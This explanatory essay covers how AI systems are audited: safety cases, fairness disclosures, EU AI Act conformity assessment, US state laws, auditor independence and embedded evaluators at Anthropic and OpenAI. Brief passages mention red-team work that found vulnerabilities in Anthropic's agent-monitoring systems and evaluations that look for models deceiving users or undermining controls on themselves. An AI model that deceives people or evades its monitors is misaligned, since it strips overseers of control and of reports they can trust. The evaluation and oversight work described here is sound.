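METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew partly on evidence from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of a risk report and answers to more than two dozen questions. In separate work, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This work provided direct evidence about the systems, the kind of evidence AAL-2 auditors mainly rely on.

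These examples suggest that the AAL-2 forecast was about right on access but too early on complete audits, since each audit covered only one kind of risk, one argument or one set of systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let some evaluators work inside their companies, which makes longer and broader audits easier. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* also describes plans for pilot audits by AVERI, a think tank that promotes auditing. The date for AAL-3 has not arrived, but that level also needs full access to every model and accounts of computing power reliable enough to expose a hidden training run.

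### Auditing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The medicines company might argue that its chatbot is safe enough for adults at home because fewer than one answer in 2,000 recommends an overdose. It supports this with two smaller claims:

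1. Before filtering, fewer than 1 percent of the chatbot's answers recommend an overdose.
2. The filter blocks 95 percent of the answers that state an excessive dose.

The company argues that if both are true, the share of overdoses that reach patients is below 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

An auditor could confirm both claims and still reject the argument. If half of the chatbot's overdoses are answers without a number, such as "take a few more", the filter misses all of those and 5 percent of the rest, or 52.5 percent of all overdoses. Up to 0.525 percent of the chatbot's answers, about one in 190, could then be overdoses that reach patients.

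An auditor checks a single claim by comparing the evidence with a decision rule fixed in advance. For a safety case, the auditor must also judge whether the smaller claims together establish the main one and whether the company has overlooked a hazard. For example, a patient might take two medicines that both contain paracetamol, follow both leaflets and still take too much. Someone must also decide whether one overdose in 2,000 answers is acceptable, which no test can settle.

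A safety case can still hold if one of its supporting claims is false. If the chatbot's failure rate before filtering turned out to be 2 percent, a better filter might compensate. The auditor therefore has to work out how much of the argument depends on each claim.

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to verify most or all aspects of a company's safety cases at AAL-2, and every material aspect at AAL-3. They also want researchers to develop a safety case for a whole company that combines evidence about its models, computers and management. Part of METR's work already resembles a safety case audit, because METR reviewed Anthropic's whole argument about automated research rather than a single test result.

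### What the report has to state

Readers often see only the auditor's conclusion, so the report has to make clear how far it extends. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, including what the auditor left out and why. Lam and colleagues add that it should show whether the system met each criterion. For an AAL-1 audit of the chatbot, the main entries might look like this:

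| Item | Entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4.2; adults' questions about doses, in English | Assuming that the result covers children |
| Access | Three weeks of black-box tests; no access to training data | Assuming that the auditor examined how the company built the model |
| Assumptions | The test questions resemble patients' questions, and the company supplied the version in use | Treating the company's word as something the auditor checked |
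| Untested matters | Long conversations; patients who take several medicines | Taking silence as approval |
| Conclusion | Limited assurance: no sign that 1 percent or more of answers recommend an overdose | Reading "no sign" as proof of safety |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, filter or leaflets, or six months after the report | Applying an old result to a new system |

The IAASB considers "substantial compliance" with a set of rules too imprecise, because readers cannot tell which rules the company broke. Reports that omit confidential evidence should state whether the omission affects the conclusion. METR, for example, stated that, except where noted, the redacted material contained nothing important to its conclusions.

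### Nine disclosures for a fairness audit

An audit's numbers also need context. Some fairness audits compare methods for reducing a model's unequal treatment of different groups and recommend one. The auditor needs to know people's race or sex, but institutions' records of these are often incomplete. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) examined this problem using US census survey data that include both race and sex. The experiment hid some of these labels from the methods being compared and covered four tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job.

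When Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8 percent of comparisons. The seed determines random steps such as which people the software samples. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3 percent of comparisons, but these changes are not by themselves evidence that missing labels make the audit unreliable, because it was already unstable with all the labels.

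Tomar proposes that a fairness audit disclose nine things:

| Disclosure | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| 1. Candidate methods | What the audit could have recommended |
| 2. Selection rule | How it chose, including how much accuracy it would give up and how it broke ties |
| 3. Identical candidates | Whether two methods with different names make the same predictions |
| 4. Rerun baseline | How often the result changes with complete labels and a new seed |
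| 5. Available labels | How many people's race or sex is known |
| 6. Pattern of missing labels | Whether some groups lose more labels than others |
| 7. Combined groups | Gaps between groups such as black women and white men, beside the gaps by race and by sex |
| 8. Accuracy for the worst-off group | Whether a method harms one group or makes predictions worse for everyone |
| 9. Identity of the worst-off group | Which group it is, and how often this changes between runs |

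The third disclosure explains why another figure is misleading. When Tomar hid every label, the recommendation changed in 60.2 percent of comparisons, more than in the reruns. But without labels, three of the five methods made identical predictions, and the audit chose among them in alphabetical order. Counting them as one method reduced the figure to 43.7 percent.

The second disclosure matters for a method that sets a different cut-off for each group. When this method narrowed a gap by race or sex, 94.2 percent of the time it also widened a gap between combined groups or reduced accuracy for the worst-off one. However, only 1.7 percent of the cases where it narrowed a gap kept enough overall accuracy for the audit's own rule to allow the method. Among those, one of these harms occurred 61.7 percent of the time, which Tomar could not distinguish from the 55 percent that arises between two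 runs of an ordinary model.

These disclosures need little extra work beyond one rerun, and no demographic data beyond what the institution already has. But the rerun baseline is probably too high, because the new seed also changed the sample of people, while hiding labels kept the sample the same. Tomar has not yet tested whether the disclosures help regulators and other readers interpret an audit.

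### Why conclusions expire

An audit conclusion lapses when the system changes in a way that matters, even if the change is an improvement, because the evidence concerns the old version. Suppose the medicines company makes such changes to its chatbot at random times, on average once every ten days. The chance that the tested version is still in use after 30 days is only about 5 percent. For most of the year, an annual audit would describe a system that patients no longer use.

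Accountants limit their conclusions in a similar way. Under the IAASB's standard, a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined, and the practitioner offers no view on whether the process will keep working. The practitioner need not keep testing after signing the report, but must respond to information that emerges later and might have changed the conclusion.

The argument under review can also change. METR expected Anthropic to revise its section on automated research, so it published both an original and an updated review. METR promised another update if further changes in the public version materially affected its opinion.

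Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these materially changes, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level. They would also check more often the things that change faster. Auditors might examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident as it happens, and use software to monitor settings and behaviour continuously. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new audit.

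Monitoring software could compare the chatbot's model, filter and leaflets with the audited versions every night. This would detect a change but not show whether the new version was safe. The software could also ask the chatbot 300 dosing questions each night and mark the answers. If the chatbot's failure rate rose from 0.5 to 3 percent, an alarm set to go off at five failures would have about a 95 percent chance of catching the change on the first night. Even if nothing changed, the alarm would go off by chance about seven times a year, so someone would have to investigate each alarm before withdrawing the audit's conclusion.

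## Showing conformity with laws, standards and a company's own rules

A company benefits from being audited against easy criteria, so it matters who writes them. In the European Union, legislators wrote the requirements for high-risk AI systems, and standards bodies are working out the details. American developers of the most capable models still largely write their own criteria.

### From the requirements to the CE marking

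The EU's AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for showing that the system conforms. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Suppose the lender in the earlier example buys its scoring model from a supplier. Scoring people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the supplier must work through seven steps:

1. Requirements: the model has to meet Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
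2. Technical documentation: the supplier describes the model's purpose, design, tests and limits in enough detail for an authority to judge whether it complies.
3. Quality management: the supplier sets up written procedures for designing, testing and changing its systems.
4. Conformity assessment: the supplier or, for some systems, an outside body checks the results of the first three steps.
5. Declaration: the supplier signs a statement that the model conforms, accepts legal responsibility for this, and keeps the statement for ten years.
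6. Marking and registration: the supplier adds the CE marking, which allows it to sell the model throughout the EU, and enters the model in an EU database.
7. Monitoring: the supplier collects data on how the model performs in use and reports serious incidents.

The supplier of a scoring model carries out the fourth step itself, under a procedure called internal control. It confirms that its quality management meets the Act's requirements and examines the documentation to see whether the model meets them too. It also checks that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. The online guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* points out that a company can't produce any of this material during the assessment.

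The CE marking on this model is therefore based on the supplier's own judgement. A buyer can tell because no identification number follows the marking, as one must when an outside body takes part in the assessment.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a model that keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications. For example, the provider could state in its documentation that the model will update itself every month and describe how its performance may change. The provider would then need a new assessment only for a substantial change outside that description.

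### Which systems need an outside assessor

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products before they go on sale. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers in seven of the eight high-risk areas listed in Annex III must follow internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". Accounts of the Act often exaggerate the role of these bodies. Verma and colleagues, for example, wrongly write that notified bodies evaluate systems for employment, education, law enforcement and government services before deployment.

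| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
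| Other biometrics | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

The biometric systems in question identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. By early December 2026, the only AI standard with legal effect under the Act covered quality management, not the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Every provider of such a system would therefore have needed a notified body if the duties had applied then.

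An AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law on that product requires an outside assessment. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU amended the Act with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. Manufacturers may still do so, but only if they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

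The medicines chatbot might take this product route. If its purpose makes it a medical device that a notified body must assess, that assessment will also cover the Act's requirements. The chatbot's maker would then face an outside examination that the credit model's supplier does not, although both systems are high-risk.

Providers can also conclude that a system in one of the Annex III areas is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. They must document their reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the documentation.

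Self-assessment is quick, and notified bodies may be too few to examine every high-risk system. But a supplier that misunderstands a requirement while building a model will probably misunderstand it again while assessing the model. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

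### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are broad. Article 15 calls for an "appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying what level a credit model needs. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing more detailed standards at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

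The standard is then "harmonised", and anyone who follows it is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to show that their method is good enough. Like the presumptions that Cen and Alur describe, this one moves the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a company's compliance has to show that the company falls short despite following the standard.

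The first of these standards, EN 18286, mainly concerns Article 17, which requires a quality management system. Its legal effect is therefore narrower than its publisher, CEN-CENELEC, suggests in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which says the standard "changes everything". A supplier that follows the standard gains no presumption that its model is accurate. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October.

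The other standards are late. Slides published by the Council of the EU show that the standards bodies were originally due to finish by April 2025, and that the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were then due to begin. The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. The logging standard should follow on 30 May 2027. If the Commission takes three months to review it, as it did with EN 18286, companies could rely on it from around the start of September, three months before the first duties apply.

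Harmonised standards also raise a question of legitimacy, because private associations write detailed criteria that then carry legal weight. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The new dates and the exemption for older systems

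The delays led the EU to postpone the duties. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the start for the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July 2026, nine days before the Annex III duties were originally due to start. The legislators attributed the postponement to missing standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

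Many systems will go unassessed for longer, because the duties apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model, so it extends to later copies. If the supplier lawfully sells its first copy of the credit model in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. This also gives the supplier a reason to put off improvements that would count as significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

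### A certified company with a faulty model

Companies can obtain certificates for the way they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections through which an organisation controls its work on AI. An outside certifier checks whether the organisation meets these requirements. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including the competence of their auditors.

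Dr. Datenschutz's German article *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* discusses which evidence now counts under the Act, covering both ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286. Both standards concern management, but only EN 18286 brings a presumption of conformity.

Suppose the supplier of the credit model holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has promised the lender forecasts within one percentage point in each of the ten bands. Its written procedure requires staff to test every new version on past loans, and a committee to approve the version if the average error across the bands is below one point. The latest version is wrong by 0.2 points in nine bands and by 3 points in the lowest. The average error is

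(9 × 0.2 + 3) / 10 = 0.48 points

The committee therefore approves the model. A certifier who samples this release finds that trained staff ran the required test, the committee met and someone filed the minutes. The certifier could correctly conclude that the supplier follows its procedure. But an auditor who compares the forecasts with the promise finds that they don't meet it in the lowest band.

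A more thorough certifier might have noticed that an average can hide a large error in one band, but certifiers assess how a company manages all the AI within the certificate's scope, which may include dozens of models. They are not there to test each model's forecasts. For this reason, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for certifying management systems, forbids companies to use the certification mark in a way that suggests a product conforms.

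The certificate is still evidence of how the supplier would deal with a fault, though weak evidence that the current model has none. A certified supplier should have a procedure for comparing forecasts with later defaults, so it is more likely to find and correct the three-point error. It should also have records that help an auditor find the cause.

Annex VII, the Act's procedure for notified bodies, requires both kinds of examination. The notified body assesses the company's quality management and, separately, the technical documentation of each system. It gets full access to the training and testing data, as far as its task requires. It can demand further tests, and must run its own if the company's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the model itself, including its parameters, only if this is necessary, other reasonable means have failed, and it makes a reasoned request. A system's certificate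 identifies the system, which the notified body may test again during its periodic audits of the company.

These rules would not expose the credit model's fault, because suppliers assess the compliance of their own credit-scoring systems. The supplier would have to notice that its procedure averages the errors.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Providers must document their models, and providers of the most capable ones must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. These models need no conformity assessment or CE marking. Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply, but the Digital Omnibus notes that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity.

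Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, each company that makes one of the most capable models describes its approach to risk in a Safety and Security Framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the requirement to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance about it. The company must describe in its framework who has each responsibility, and an auditor can check this by reading the framework and interviewing those people. Companies should also promote a "healthy risk culture", which takes much more judgement to assess.

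Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company. It can also evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU. For the evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. It can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

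The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office further powers over many of the systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, such as a chatbot made by the developer of its underlying model. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. The AI Office can also appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by the AI Office can face penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or up to €5 million a day for a company with an average daily turnover of €100 million. Officials can enter only premises in the EU, so they could not use this power to inspect a data centre in Virginia.

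### Rules that companies write for themselves

California relies more heavily on companies' own rules. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law lists topics the framework must cover but does not set an acceptable level of risk or require an outside audit.

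A company that writes its own criteria can comply by promising little. Suppose developer A promises not to release any model that completes more than 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks, while developer B promises only to "consider further safeguards" for models with significant hacking skills. A releases a model that completes 22 percent of the tasks. B releases one that completes 60 percent, after holding a meeting to consider further safeguards and rejecting them. An auditor would have to report that A broke its rules and B followed its own, although B's model is more capable of hacking. If the state then fined A, other developers would learn to write vague frameworks like B's.

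B's promise is probably too vague to be a suitable criterion under the IAASB's standard. But if A had set its limit at 90 percent, the limit would be precise and still offer little protection.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues for California's approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies because AI changes so fast, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives government bodies the power to check the companies' claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules.

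This is a good argument for starting with companies' own rules, but it also implies that the state should tighten them as evidence accumulates. Singer and colleagues say that California should go beyond SB 53 and needs a stronger system for evaluating models. They also consider how much detail the state requires in the frameworks to be an important choice. If California required measurable limits, B could not satisfy the law by promising to consider something. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, which has an interest in how strictly states regulate it.

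SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent outside audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law sets rules for what auditors can see, how long companies keep the results and what companies publish. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws and commented on the Illinois bill, gives no date for the first audits. It does not list New York among the three states that took steps towards outside audits in 2026.

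California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only instructs a state commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation. California is therefore preparing standards for auditors but does not require developers covered by SB 53 to hire one, whereas Illinois has made outside audits compulsory.

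### An auditor hired before the standards exist

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also promised to hire outside auditors in a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

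An auditor who starts work on 31 December may therefore have no standards for the controls for a month, after which the company itself will supply them. Suppose the auditor finds that in December a company's AI agents ran 1,000 commands with special privileges, and that a person reviewed 970 of them. Without a standard, the auditor cannot say whether reviewing 97 percent is enough to comply. Zhao and colleagues note a similar gap in a draft internet standard for AI agents, which leaves each organisation to supply the policy and the criteria for compliance.

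The auditor can still do useful work:

- Report facts without a verdict. Accountants call this an agreed-upon procedures engagement: the practitioner carries out specified checks, such as counting the reviewed commands, and reports the findings without giving an assurance conclusion.
- Check promises that already exist. A company that has published a framework under SB 53 has to follow it now, whatever the accord's standards eventually require.
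- Comment on the draft standards. The auditor can point out vague terms, such as "adequate" review of commands.
- Secure the records. If the company's logs do not show who reviewed each command, nobody will be able to audit January's work in March.

If the company learns in early January that it reviewed 97 percent of December's commands, it can adopt a standard of 95 percent at the end of the month and pass its first audit without changing anything. That standard might be reasonable, but readers could not tell whether the company chose it for safety or because it had already met it. The company could avoid this doubt by setting the standard before it sees the count. If it has already seen the count, the auditor can publish it next to the standard and state that the count came first.

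## The independence of the auditor

Each company that signed the White House accord is to hire its own auditor. Choosing the auditor gives the company some influence over the result, but how much depends on the rest of the arrangement. Independence has at least six parts:

- Appointment: who chooses the auditor and its staff?
- Payment: who pays, and can they stop paying?
- Scope: who decides which systems and questions the audit covers?
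- Access: who decides what the auditor can see?
- Publication: who decides what readers learn?
- Removal: who can end the work?

An auditor can be independent in most of these respects and still miss serious problems. Suppose the medicines company lets a regulator choose and pay its auditor, opens all its files, and gives up any right to dismiss the auditor or edit the report. It keeps only the right to set the audit's scope, which it limits to questions about adults. The auditor will not find the chatbot's mistakes about children's doses, even though it is free to publish all its findings.

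When ProPublica examined COMPAS, it chose its own subject, paid its own reporters and published without Northpointe's permission, but it never saw the software.

A company can also obstruct researchers it never hired by cutting off their access to its site. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with data donated by volunteers.

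### What each kind of auditor gains and loses

| Auditor | Access | Doubts about credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Usually the widest: staff, code, drafts and the whole development process | The company appoints, pays and can dismiss the team, and seldom publishes its results |
| Outside firm paid by the company | Whatever the contract allows, often including confidential documents and interviews | The company chooses the firm, may set the scope and can hire another firm next year |
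| Government inspectors | Whatever the law allows, even if the company objects | Inspectors may lack expertise, and their government may want its own AI industry to succeed |
| Unpaid outside researchers | The public product, public records and donated data | The company can say that they misunderstood the system, and they often cannot prove otherwise |

The rules around an auditor can change these tendencies. An internal team gains some protection if it reports to a committee of the board, because then the manager whose project it criticises cannot dismiss it. Government inspection loses much of its independence if the government delegates it to the company being inspected, as the American aviation regulator did with Boeing.

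In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues argue that policies on algorithmic audits have neglected third-party participation. They find that audits in other fields differ widely in design. Legislators who require outside audits of AI therefore also have to decide how outsiders get access, who selects them and what happens after they report.

### The "auditee pays" problem

Companies usually pay for their own financial audits, which gives auditors a reason to please them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts.

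The incentive is easy to state. An auditor who cares only about money gains by softening a critical report when

*r* × *F* > *e* × *C*

Here *r* is how much a critical report raises the chance of losing the client, and *F* is the future profit the auditor expects from that client. *e* is the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and *C* is what the auditor would lose if that happened.

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $2.5 million over the next five years from the medicines company it audits, and a critical report raises the chance of losing that income by 40 percentage points. The report then costs the auditor $1 million on average. If softening the report carries a 5 percent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $10 million, softening it costs only $500,000 on average. Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately, but the same financial pressure can lead an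 honest auditor to interpret an ambiguous result generously.

Companies can also shop for a lenient auditor. If each of five auditors has a 30 percent chance of approving a poor system, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. A company that privately consults all five and hires the most favourable will probably get a clean report, even if all five are honest.

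**Pooled funding** reduces *r*. Companies pay into a common fund, which chooses an auditor for each of them and pays a set fee, so no company can punish a critical auditor by taking its business elsewhere. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides the best evidence, from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. Under that system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

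The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much pooled payment would achieve alone. It is also easier to repeat a measurement at a chimney than a judgement about whether an AI company manages its risks well. If the AI companies controlled the fund, they could still collectively favour lenient auditors.

**Accreditation** sets a minimum standard of competence and raises *C*, because an auditor can lose its licence. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. An accredited auditor may still depend on its client for money, so accreditation works best alongside other remedies.

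Cooling-off periods put time between working for a company and auditing it. An auditor who hopes to join a company next year has a reason to be lenient now, and one who left it last year may be judging former colleagues or their own past work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that audit while at the firm. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

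**An overseer of auditors** raises *e*. The model for it is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and approves its rules, and fees on listed companies and brokers fund it. If a similar body re-examined one AI audit in five and recognised every softened report among them, softening a report would cost the auditor in the example at least $2 million on average, twice what it would save.

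Brundage and colleagues want the overseer for AI to be a non-profit that could revoke accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. They hope such a body would keep pace with the industry better than a government agency would. But it would need to see the confidential evidence behind each audit, or it could check little more than the auditor's paperwork.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

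Two arrangements from late 2026 remove the fee but leave the company in control of much else. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, citing the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, names METR as the first to get it. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports, a term that Boero (2026) also emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

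OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Part | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
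|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve the staff it sends |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models | No fee, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks |
| Scope | In the autumn assessment, how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception |
| Access | Like an employee's | A handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
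| Publication | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models that it uses only internally |
| Removal | No law obliges Anthropic to keep METR | The pilot ends after six weeks, with a fuller one intended for early 2027 |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators, since nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but thinks the company has retreated from the promise.

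The restriction on internal models most limits what the public will learn. Transluce will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI has not released. If it finds that this model deceives users, it can tell the company and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it cannot publish the result. Transluce has the right to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

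Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that nobody reads the alerts from a monitoring system, readers might therefore learn only that OpenAI declined to attest to something. Apollo could still explain how this limited its conclusions.

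METR's work at OpenAI concerns the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR would set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has a less independent role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the company being audited might buy the auditor, the auditor has as much reason to be agreeable as one who hopes for a job there.

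An evaluator that works without a fee still depends on AI companies for access to their models. In the formula above, *F* can stand for the value of future access instead of future profit. Non-profits such as METR exist to study advanced models, and they need the companies' permission to study unreleased ones. METR acknowledges on its home page that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they measure and sell the use of their models.

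Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. Gyges also points to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants.

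The objection about removal still applies to the terms Anthropic announced a month later. But METR's record is evidence that it does not simply protect the company. In its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim that the risk from models that automate research was very low. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the company's conclusion, because other evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not do such research.

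That criticism did Anthropic little harm, since METR agreed with the main conclusion. A finding that the company had told the public something misleading would be a harder test of independence.

### METR's findings of November 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including a section on AI that speeds up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The private version, which METR could read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

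The public wording was accurate for that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

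METR published its own estimate on the same day, 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

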